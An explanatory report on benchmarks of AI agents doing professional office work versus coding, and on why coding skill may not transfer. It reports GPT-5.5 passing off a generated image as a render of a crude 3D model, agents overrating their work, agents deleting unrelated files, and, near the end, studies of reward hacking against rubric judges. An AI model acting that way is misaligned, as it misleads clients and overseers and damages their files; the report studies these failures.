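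The October results come from one research organisation, which also set the standard for judging the work. The models had a single attempt, so they could not get comments on a draft, as a new employee normally would. Some of the work might have needed only one round of corrections. The researchers conclude only that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch."

### Projects spread across thousands of files

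Epoch gave models about as much background as a new hire would have, but AA-Briefcase gives them far more material to sort through. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects, each several weeks long, in data science, product management, banking operations and strategy for heavy industry. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months developing them. The projects' 91 tasks call for deliverables such as financial models, board presentations and design mock-ups.

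The information for these deliverables is scattered across nearly 2,000 files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some of the sources contradict one another, and a single task can involve hundreds of files. A model does each task in a separate run, without its own submissions from earlier weeks, so it has to understand a long project from the records but doesn't have to deal with the consequences of its earlier decisions.

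Each deliverable receives three grades. A rubric checks whether the model followed the instructions, found requirements hidden in the files, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Separate pairwise comparisons show which of two models' deliverables has the better analysis and which looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines the three results into an Elo-style rating. Grading presentation separately from correctness helps expose work that looks polished but is wrong.

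In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall rating, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5. Yet it passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. Fable 5 has since had two successors, so these figures don't describe the current frontier.

To measure the effect of scattered information, Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest set of files a model would have to read to pass each check. Stronger models, meaning those that passed at least 30% of checks overall, passed about 55% of the checks that required only the task's instructions and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Weaker models' scores fell more steeply. Scattered information made the work harder, but the stronger models failed about 45% of the checks even when the instructions contained everything they needed.

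Models that inspected images of their files before submitting them tended to produce better-presented work. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, the two leaders on presentation, did this an average of 21 and 12 times per task. GPT-5.4 Mini did it about twice per task, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview about once in ten tasks. This is only a correlation, and the models that inspected most were also stronger in other ways. Artificial Analysis did not test whether requiring a weaker model to inspect its files would improve their presentation.

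Writing more did not by itself produce better work. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote slightly more per task than Fable 5 (146,000 tokens against 139,000), but its overall rating was about 720 points lower. Fable 5 was expensive, at more than $31 per task. GLM-5.2 rated only about 90 points below Opus 4.8 and cost less than a quarter as much.

### Freelance projects that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index uses jobs that clients commissioned, unlike Artificial Analysis's projects, which the company wrote for its test. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI collected 240 past projects for the index from freelancers on Upwork. Each includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished work. Epoch AI, which reviewed three benchmarks of professional work in February 2026, reports that the projects took freelancers an average of 29 hours by their own estimates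 and cost clients about $600. All the freelancers had worked at least 2,000 hours and earned at least $23,000 on Upwork when they did the projects.

The projects include architecture, animation, music, data analysis and web applications. One client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. Because evaluators have to judge the results by looking or listening, multimedia work makes up a far larger share of the collection than of the labour market.

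Human evaluators compare the agent's deliverable with the freelancer's, as a reasonable client would. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they consider the agent's work at least as good. When the benchmark came out in 2025, the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six of the 240 projects. Scale AI calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720. That is less than $290 per successful project, so it succeeded mostly on cheaper jobs.

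The highest rate rose more than sixfold within eight months. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives rates of 15.8% (38 projects) for Fable 5, 8.3% (20 projects) for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% (15 projects) for GPT-5.5.

Better models are only part of the explanation, because the test conditions also improved. In the early tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project required one. They could also operate programs on screen by clicking and typing. A second agent, acting as a demanding client, opened the files and checked them against the brief, and the first agent revised its work until the second accepted it or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety added the second agent because agents tended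 to overrate their own work.

Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, although its higher prices offset much of the difference. The 15.8% is therefore a good estimate of what a well-equipped agent could do in mid-2026, but the rise from 2.5% is larger than the improvement in the models themselves.

The Center for AI Safety also found that agents' success rates stayed level or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased, whereas the calculation of a time horizon assumes that longer tasks are harder. Agents could finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or testing a game as it runs. A time horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects a model can complete.

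### Reports, legal questions and financial models

OpenAI's GDPval covers more conventional office work. OpenAI started with the nine industries that contribute most to US economic output and chose 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on computers. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in total, and needed about seven hours on average to complete each one.

In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a customer. The model receives the request and a price spreadsheet, and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and return an Excel file. Another task is to write a report on an insurance claim, based on notes from two investigators. Experts in the field then compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie.

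By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied 14%. Its combined score of 74% was the highest Epoch AI found in its review. Several generations of models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. But about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has passed, which gives models an advantage that a real worker doesn't have. For example, one task asks for a forecast of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can look up what happened.

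*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), from the recruitment and AI training company Mercor, focuses on investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. To create realistic records, teams of professionals acted out projects for 5 to 10 days. One member of each team played the client, and the others sent messages, did research and made spreadsheets and slides. This produced 33 project environments with an average of 166 files each. Experts then wrote 480 tasks that a model can complete using only those files and the programs supplied.

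In a short example, a banker asks for a company's price-to-earnings ratio. The agent has to find the share price implied by one financial model and the earnings per share in accounts with a particular date, then divide the price by the earnings. The answer is a single number, but an agent that uses the wrong version of the accounts gets it wrong. Most of the benchmark's 480 tasks also ask for a written reply, and only 58 require the agent to create or edit a file.

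In Mercor's benchmark, a model judge checks each answer against one to ten criteria, and the agent must meet all of them. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest score, 24.0%, when the benchmark was released in January 2026, and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 30% by February. The three best models at launch scored 5 to 7 points lower on tasks that required a file.

The agents were also inconsistent. Vidgen and colleagues ran each task eight times. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once on 40.0% of the tasks, but in all eight attempts on only 11.0%. On 29.0% of the tasks, then, a firm using it could get a correct answer on one attempt and a wrong one on another.

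Agents' Last Exam (ALE) tests agents on professional work across many fields and divides its tasks into tiers of difficulty. *Claude Fable 5 Scores Zero on ALE's Hardest Tier*, from the Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart, reports that Fable 5 passed no tasks in the top tier soon after its release in June 2026. The model had just taken first place on Agent Arena, which ranks agents on long tasks from real use, so even a leading model still could not complete some professional tasks. The zero applies only to the hardest tier, and Anthropic has since replaced the model.

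### Why the results disagree

Three of these tests evaluated GPT-5.2 at about the same time. Experts judged its work at least as good as a professional's on 71% of GDPval tasks. It passed 23.0% of the tasks on APEX-Agents and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Its settings and tools varied slightly between tests, but most of the spread in scores must come from differences in the tasks and in how people graded the work.

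| Benchmark | Material supplied | Grading | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Only what the task needs | Human experts | Better than a professional's work, or a tie | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | About 166 files, many irrelevant | Model judge | Every criterion met | 30% (February 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | Only what the project needs | Human evaluators | At least as good as the freelancer's work | 15.8% (mid-2026) |
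| AA-Briefcase | Hundreds of files per task | Rubric and pairwise comparisons | Every rubric check passed | 3% (June 2026) |
| Epoch Automation Reports | A new hire's context | Epoch's criteria for staff | Work that Epoch would accept unchanged | No task (October 2026) |

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both supply only the material a task needs, so the amount of material can't explain the largest gap. Both also compare the result with a professional's, but GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, while Remote Labor Index tasks involve making things like 3D models and videos. Models were much weaker at visual work, and their tools made this worse. For example, the early agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so they had to use less capable substitutes.

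Context matters more in the comparison between GDPval and APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents tasks are shorter, taking an expert about two hours, yet models succeed on far fewer of them. In APEX-Agents, an agent has to find the right documents among duplicates, half-finished work and files from unrelated projects, whereas in GDPval someone has already done this. APEX-Agents also tested frontier models on draft tasks and revised the tasks to make them harder. Epoch AI could not tell how much this made them unrepresentative of ordinary work.

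Tests that measure preference can also give higher scores than tests that measure acceptance, because the winner of a comparison may still need changes. Epoch AI noted that little is known about how OpenAI encourages its experts to think like paying customers instead of reacting to superficial qualities. That concern is reasonable, since graders in the 2023 consultant experiment found AI users' arguments more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong. The Remote Labor Index also uses comparisons, but its evaluators must judge from a client's point of view, and the freelancer's version is work that someone paid for.

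APEX-Agents and AA-Briefcase grade a model's work against a list of criteria rather than comparing it with a professional's, and the model must meet every criterion to pass a task. This can lower scores considerably. Gemini 3 Flash met 39.5% of the criteria on APEX-Agents on average but completed only 24.0% of the tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a mistake in one figure or a single overlooked instruction would prevent a presentation from getting a full pass. A manager might forgive one such mistake, so a full pass can be a stricter standard than acceptance.

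The choice of grader has less effect when the answer is a fact. Vidgen and colleagues compared the APEX-Agents judge with human experts on 747 verdicts, and the judge was right 98.5% of the time. It only had to decide whether an answer contained something like the correct ratio.

Freelance work is much harder to judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a frontier agent, which opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the tested system's work. The center adjusted the judge to match human verdicts on four older systems, then tried it on newer ones. The judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order, but its success rates for the two newest models were more than twice the human figures (17.9% versus 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% versus 8.33% for Opus 4.8).

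A bathroom renovation task shows how such a judge can go wrong. The client wanted a floor plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of the new room. GPT-5.5 built a crude, misshapen 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that it passed off as a view of the 3D model. A judge can discover this only by opening the 3D file, which requires skill with design software that many agents still lack.

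Researchers also disagree about which work to test. Kan and colleagues object that the fields in GDPval and Agents' Last Exam were chosen by share of economic output or from O*NET, the US government's classification of occupations. They think AI's effects will be concentrated in fewer fields. Their own benchmark, GDPx, covers 11 of these, including finance, law, chip design and software engineering, but leaves out government and real estate. This selection is sensible for comparing the most expensive models, but it would be a poor basis for estimating how much of the whole economy's office work models can do.

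### How the work falls short

The most basic failure is a deliverable that is missing or unusable. Scale AI found that 35.7% of the failed submissions it examined from the first Remote Labor Index tests were incomplete or malformed. Some agents handed in videos that stopped too early, left out source files or submitted an empty folder. Weaker models still usually failed this way on AA-Briefcase. They missed relevant files, produced unusable output or produced nothing.

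More often, the agent delivered what the client had ordered, but the quality was too low for a client to accept. This happened in 45.6% of the failed submissions. Newer models do better but don't always reach a professional standard. In one project, the client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different shape of stone, including a 3D model and realistic pictures in two colours of gold. Fable 5's ring was far better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, were simple rounded shapes that looked careless up close. The Center for AI Safety would not have accepted the ring as finished work, nor Fable 5's tree-care advertisement or bathroom renovation.

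When stronger models failed on AA-Briefcase, it was more often because they overlooked a requirement in the instructions or the files. For example, a manager might ask for a slide deck for the board after a Slack message the previous week said that the directors want all amounts in euros. A model that missed the message might produce a clear and accurate deck in dollars. Nothing on the slides would look wrong, so the manager would notice the problem only if they remembered the message.

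Errors of analysis were common among both strong and weak models. The error in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment is especially hard to fix because the model based a conclusion on it. To repair the report, someone would have to correct the token budget, run the experiment again and reconsider the finding.

GPT-5.5's bathroom picture is a different kind of failure, because GPT-5.5 covered up a crude 3D model with an image that only looked like what the client wanted. A client who saw the 3D model alone would have known to ask for another attempt, but with the picture beside it, the client might have approved a design that didn't exist.

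Agents also occasionally delete files they have no reason to touch. No APEX-Agents task calls for deleting a file, but agents did so in 36 of 30,720 runs (about one in 850), and 21 of those runs were by GPT-5.2. Although such deletions are rare, a client file may be lost before anyone has checked the agent's work, whereas a bad report does no harm until someone uses it.

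## Is coding really ahead of interface and office work?

GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, Zapier's test of office work under company rules. These scores don't establish that Astra is better at coding, because they aren't on a common scale. Each is the share of a particular set of tasks that the model completed, and the people who wrote the tasks decided how hard they would be. If Zapier had not made its easier tasks harder, Astra would have scored higher without being any better at office work.

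AutomationBench's all-or-nothing grading also lowers its scores. The data company Surge AI tested GPT-5.5 on 100 requests about complex PDFs from professional work. The model met 76.8% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 25% of the requests.

OpenAI's table gives no human scores for DeepSWE or AutomationBench, so a model that passes half of DeepSWE could be far better or far worse than a programmer. If programmers would get 95% on DeepSWE and office workers 45% on AutomationBench, Astra would be closer to human level in office work. GDPval includes a human standard, because experts compare each model's work with a professional's, and Epoch AI notes that they don't know which is which. A model that wins half of these comparisons is about as good as the professionals.

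Choosing different tests can reverse the order. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 67.4% on DeepSWE and 31.4% on AutomationBench, a lead of 36 points for coding. But Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists it at 68.6% on APEX-Agents, the test of banking, consulting and legal work, which Mercor has revised since January. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) gives it 38.8% on repairs and changes to private company code, such as billing and tax calculations. On these two tests, the model's office work score is about 30 points higher than its coding score. Real-SWE has only ten tasks, so its score is imprecise, but there is no particular reason to compare DeepSWE with AutomationBench instead.

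### What one release shows

Comparing two models on the same tests avoids some of these problems, because the tasks and grading stay fixed. The table shows GPT-6 Astra's gains over GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's September announcement. The last column is the gain divided by the difference between Sol's score and 100%.

| Test | OpenAI's category | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points | Share of shortfall removed |
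|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutomationBench | Professional | 18.1% | 41.4% | 23.3 | 28% |
| Internal database migration tasks | Coding | 42.7% | 63.9% | 21.2 | 37% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding | 37.3% | 57.9% | 20.6 | 33% |
| BenchCAD | Professional | 83.3% | 95.9% | 12.6 | 75% |
| Internal data science tasks | Professional | 30.5% | 40.9% | 10.4 | 15% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding | 47.5% | 53.3% | 5.8 | 11% |
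| Internal design tasks | Professional | 47.4% | 50.0% | 2.6 | 5% |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Coding | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.4 | 5% |

The point gains are weak evidence that office work is catching up while coding stands still. AutomationBench had the largest gain and DeepSWE the smallest, but Sol had only 27.3 points left to gain on DeepSWE, compared with 81.9 on AutomationBench. Astra gained a larger share of the points left on two of the coding tests than on AutomationBench. Coding and office work also each had both large and small gains. OpenAI says it gave Astra "targeted training for professional environments", so the jump on AutomationBench may reflect where OpenAI put its effort, and another release could have a different pattern.

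Models from different companies can score alike on one coding test and far apart on another. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash nearly matched Astra on DeepSWE but scored only 19.1% on Terminal-Bench, a third of Astra's score. Gemini may be good at changing existing programs but poor at working from a command line. Or the tasks that remain unsolved on DeepSWE may be faulty or unusually hard, so that models of very different ability all score near 74%. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but they show that a single test is a poor measure of coding ability.

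The line between coding and office work is blurred. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* classes AutomationBench as knowledge work and Terminal-Bench as coding, but in both, an agent sends text commands to software and a program checks the result. OpenAI gives scores on AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE for five models. The models rank in almost the same order on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench, with a rank correlation of 0.9. The rank correlation between Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, the other coding test, is only 0.3. Five models are far too few to establish a pattern, and most of the differences on DeepSWE are small, but the kind of task may matter more than whether a programmer or an office worker would normally do it. Epoch's staff likewise found that the best models did well on clearly defined tasks, including coding and data analysis.

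### Time horizons outside software

One way to put different kinds of work on a common scale is to ask how long a task takes a person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) did this for nine existing benchmarks. Where only a model's overall score was public, the calculation had four steps:

1. Estimate how long each task takes people.
2. Take the model's average score on the whole benchmark.
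3. Assume that success falls with task length as steeply as on METR's own software tasks. There, each doubling of the length cut the odds of success by a factor of about 1.8.
4. Find the time horizon that would produce the model's actual average.

On software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had time horizons (the length of task they could handle) of 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these doubled every two to six months. On tests of operating a computer or website, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A model that could handle 100-minute software tasks could handle desktop tasks of only one to two and a half minutes. But horizons for computer use were growing about as fast, so computer use was roughly two years behind.

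This is the best evidence that coding was once far ahead of at least one part of office work. It is weaker than it looks, because METR had no task-level results for OSWorld, the desktop test, and had to assume the slope in step 3. OSWorld's creators had also traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which are little evidence of how well a model understands the work. However, inaccurate clicking might not explain the equally short horizons on WebArena, where agents could read the web page's structure. None of the nine benchmarks covered writing reports, making slides or designing interfaces.

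Desktop horizons have grown a lot since then. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 44.3% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. That gives a horizon of a little over an hour, using METR's assumed slope and treating every task as taking the median 1.6 hours. If the software horizon at the frontier is about a working week, as The Information reported, it is still around 30 times longer. This estimate is very rough because the models differ and because the strict standard of full completion shortens the desktop horizon.

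METR itself is cautious about such comparisons. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on software tasks, where its data are best, at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95% confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

A time horizon may not mean much for some office work. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings of text that 41 models had written for workplace tasks. They found that making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to roughly 53%. With the slope METR assumed, the same change would lower the rate from 60% to about 17%.

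When task length affects success so little, a small change in the required success rate changes the horizon a lot. In late 2025, frontier models succeeded on more than 70% of the tasks that take people an hour and a half, but their horizon at an 80% success rate was at most about five minutes. METR excluded benchmarks from its main analysis when length had too weak an effect on success, and the slope in this study is only about a third of METR's minimum. Part of the difference may come from errors in the workers' self-reported durations, which would make length appear to matter less than it does.

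### Many jobs under one grading scheme

Mertens and colleagues also offer one of the broadest comparisons of coding with other work under the same grading rules. Their 6,648 tasks come from the O\*NET classification. People with experience of the job rated each response from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher meant a manager would accept it without edits.

| Job family | Accepted without edits | Average time for a person |
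|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4% | 14.1 hours |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |

Computer work is level with business and finance here, and 8 points behind office support. Much of that gap probably reflects task length. If computer tasks took about as long as office tasks, the slope for computer work would put their success rate at about 61%, which still would not put them ahead.

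The study does not overturn the results from agent tests, because it tested only text replies. Raters did not judge whether a program ran, a web page worked or a spreadsheet had the right format. The researchers also used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of a person's time, which removed much of the work that models handle worst. The averages cover small and old models as well as the best ones, and all the results predate 2026. The study does show that when a model only has to produce usable text, programmers' tasks are no easier for it than those of many other workers.

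GDPx uses agents instead and tests much stronger models. The research firm SemiAnalysis built it with specialist companies that supplied tasks in 11 fields. When the benchmark came out in early November, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest overall score, 12.0%. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that Opus 5.5 led in quantitative trading, hardware design and chip design. GPT-6 Astra led in materials science and in tasks related to self-improving AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon was narrowly ahead in software engineering. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

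GDPx grades finance and legal tasks as pass or fail unless someone selects partial credit, so a nearly perfect financial model and an empty file both get zero. Those zeros therefore don't establish that models can do some frontier software engineering but no frontier office work. Kan and colleagues switched to partial credit in a second leaderboard to get more information from these fields. The designers also wanted tasks that a leading model would solve less than a fifth of the time, and how far a field falls below that mark depends partly on how its tasks were written. SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 206 tasks, fewer than 20 per field on average, and most fields have a single supplier. A gap between law and software scores therefore also reflects how two companies differ on what makes a task hard.

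GDPx is more useful for comparing models within a field, because they all face the same tasks. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest overall score at 19.3%, followed by Fable 5.2 at 16.4%. Yet Kan and colleagues describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering, so the best model overall may not be among the best at coding. Scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) are harder to interpret. Some models' safety filters block part of the work in these fields, so a low score can reflect refusals rather than a lack of skill.

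### How much one general ability explains

We can also check whether models that do well on one test do well on others. If coding and office work depended on unrelated skills, a model's coding score would not help predict its office work score.

Models that score well on one benchmark usually score well on others. Epoch AI compared how more than a dozen benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The small drop suggests that much of what makes a model good at one kind of test also helps with others. But the categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so the study did not directly compare coding with office work.

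These correlations are also higher because they mix old and new models. Almost any test will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, so even tests of unrelated skills will correlate. A correlation among models released within the same few months would be much stronger evidence of a shared ability. Epoch notes that benchmarks may correlate less over such a narrow period.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) treats the common part of the scores as a single quantity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the statistical approach. In the version that Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out, a model's predicted score on a benchmark is

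score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. The software finds the values that best fit all the known scores. Epoch then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Suppose a model has a capability of 160, and a coding test and an office test both have a slope of 0.1. If the coding test has a difficulty of 150 and the office test 164, the formula predicts scores of 73% and 40%. Those are close to Astra's scores on DeepSWE and AutomationBench, but here the gap comes entirely from the difficulty of the tests, because the imaginary model has the same capability on both.

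A single ability does not easily explain everything in OpenAI's table. For one rise in capability to account for both of Astra's gains over Sol, AutomationBench would need a slope about 16 times as steep as DeepSWE's. The formula also implies that two models with nearly equal DeepSWE scores have nearly equal capability, and so should score about the same on Terminal-Bench. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra have nearly equal DeepSWE scores, but their Terminal-Bench scores clearly differ. Either DeepSWE no longer distinguishes between strong models, or the models have partly separate skills.

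Epoch also calculates versions of the index for single fields, such as mathematics and software engineering. *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that in most generations, Anthropic's models have done better on software tests than their general scores predict. Their shortfall in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores. These scores compare models with each other, not with people, so a typical model would get equal scores for code and slides even if every model were superhuman at code and hopeless at slides. The field versions also cannot show which skill is improving faster, because Epoch's method makes them all rise at the same overall pace.

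The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a measure of general capability, leaves out Elo-style ratings such as those for web development because, according to Epoch AI, every benchmark in it must have scores between 0 and 1. The index therefore doesn't count the votes behind those ratings, which reward attractive pages, and a high ECI does not guarantee good front-end design.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for more than one ability in the same kind of data. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum, unrelated to the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. The first of these components accounted for about half the variation and gave positive weight to every benchmark listed for it, from science questions to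 SWE-bench Verified, which fits the idea of a general ability.

The second component was much weaker and only borderline distinguishable from noise. It gave high weights to tests of agents working in a simulated company or on a desktop, and negative weights to video understanding, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch connects this profile with Anthropic's focus on coding agents. If that is right, the models built for coding were also unusually good at office computer work, though comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. This would be evidence against coding skill coming at the expense of office skill.

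One component explains half the variation, which is a lot, but the other half reflects other abilities and noise. Epoch also had to fill in missing scores using similar models, which may have made the general pattern look stronger. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), which analysed more than 4,000 models on a public leaderboard, warns that combined scores contain substantial measurement noise. Analyses also disagree on the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another that year that found only one. It attributes such conflicts to samples that do not meet the conditions for this kind of analysis, such as having tests that cover all the relevant abilities.

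Even a perfect correlation between coding and office scores would not show that models are equally good at both. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on an office test than on a coding test, the correlation would be 1 despite the gap. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, makes the related point that "general" intelligence in psychology describes correlations between abilities, not how many abilities someone has.

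### One ability or several?

Epoch's analysis describes two possible explanations for the shared pattern. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. Coding and office scores then differ because the tasks differ in difficulty. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers can afford to train for them all.

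Several findings support the deep explanation. Correlations between categories are nearly as high as those within them, and Mertens and colleagues found that newer models improved by broadly similar amounts in most job families. In METR's study, desktop horizons rose at about the same rate as software horizons, though they were much shorter. But the contingent explanation could also account for all of this if developers kept training for everything at once.

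Evidence for the contingent explanation comes mainly from the exceptions. Claude models had a recognisable profile for several generations, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads GDPx despite its weakness in software engineering. Developers also pay for specialised training data in particular industries, which would be odd if general improvement made models better in those industries anyway. None of this is conclusive, and Epoch points out that training on one industry's tasks might still improve a model at others.

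Models probably have a large shared ability and smaller skills that depend on what a developer trains for. If so, it makes little sense to say that coding in general is ahead. Software has a long lead over desktop work in time horizons, but no lead when workers judge written answers. No common scale exists for interface design.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations with an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for. A strong relationship between models' results on it and their general capability would favour a single deep ability, while a weak one would favour separate skills. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests that top models fail also attract the most attention, which would bias the sample. EBR-bench, which Epoch AI introduced in July, uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from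 experience. The best models struggle with it, but a hard test can produce low scores under either explanation, so how the models rank would be more informative.

An experiment would give stronger evidence than any of these correlations. A developer could give one of two copies of a model extra training in coding, then test both on new office tasks under the same grading rules. If the extra training improved office work about as much as coding, the two would depend largely on one ability. If only coding improved, they would be separate skills that usually rise together because developers train both.

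## Why might coding skill fail to carry over?

Researchers have run small experiments on models whose weights are public to test whether skills transfer, meaning that a model improves on tasks the training left out. Training on code or mathematics sometimes helps with other work, sometimes makes no difference and sometimes makes the model worse at it.

Coding skill might not transfer for at least five possible reasons. Code is easier to grade than a design or a report. AI developers have more reason to train on code, and better data for it. A model writes a page or a slide as text, without seeing it. Office work depends on unstated requirements. Finally, a model may be able to do better work than it does by default. Several of these reasons may apply at once, but each calls for a different remedy.

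### Code is easier to grade

Developers first train a model to predict text. Most then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training makes its more successful attempts more likely. This requires a reward, a number for how good each attempt was. A verifiable reward is one that a program can compute, for example by running tests. For the sorting function that crashes on missing dates, the training might go like this:

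1. The model attempts the repair eight times. It chooses its words partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs the hidden tests on each patch. The reward is 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.
3. The program compares each attempt with the other seven. In a common method called GRPO, it calculates

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

4. The training software adjusts the model so that the choices it made in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.
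5. The model goes on to the next task.

If two of the eight patches pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each successful patch then has an advantage of 1.73 and each failed one has −0.58. If all eight fail, their rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them. This happens often on hard tasks. A model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails all eight about 66% of the time.

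Partial credit reduces this waste. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) rewarded a model for the share of requested checks its patch passed, so a patch that passed 3 of 12 earned 0.25. A patch that broke anything that previously worked earned zero, even if it passed all 12. Without this rule, the model could have gained points for new features while damaging old ones.

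A program can only partly grade a slide deck that explains last quarter's sales to a company's board. It can check that the file opens and that the totals are right, but not whether the main point is clear or whether a director would find a chart misleading. People can judge those things, but slowly. Even Mehta and colleagues' fairly small training run involved almost 14,000 attempts. At 15 minutes per deck, one person would need about 3,500 hours to grade that many.

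Developers can use a model judge with a rubric instead, but judges make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly slow training. Consistent mistakes are worse because the model learns to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if the rubric requires the cause of a fall in sales and a figure to support it, a judge may consistently give full credit for the figure alone. The model then produces more slide decks with figures and no explanation.

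Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect on written answers to medical and scientific questions. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. At regular intervals, they had three frontier models check the rubric items for which the model had just begun to earn credit. With the weak judge, the share of this new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine during training. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a requirement.

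A better judge does not help if the rubric is incomplete. When the three frontier models used the rubric, they preferred the medical answers of the model trained with the stronger judge on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and very little was on things it should avoid. The trained model wrote longer answers with more false statements. On a seven-point scale, its answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness and 0.85 for factual correctness. The same incentive could produce a slide deck that has every requested chart but is too crowded to read.

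Adding up points for separate items also lets a model offset a serious omission with minor extras. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives an example from medical advice in which the instruction to call 911 came only after 2,165 characters. Grouping the same rubric items so that they had to be met together recovered a third of the quality lost in training, while shortening the answers recovered almost none. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and length among the tricks that work on model judges. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes one countermeasure, which is to vary the rubric reward during training so that a simple template no longer earns a high score.

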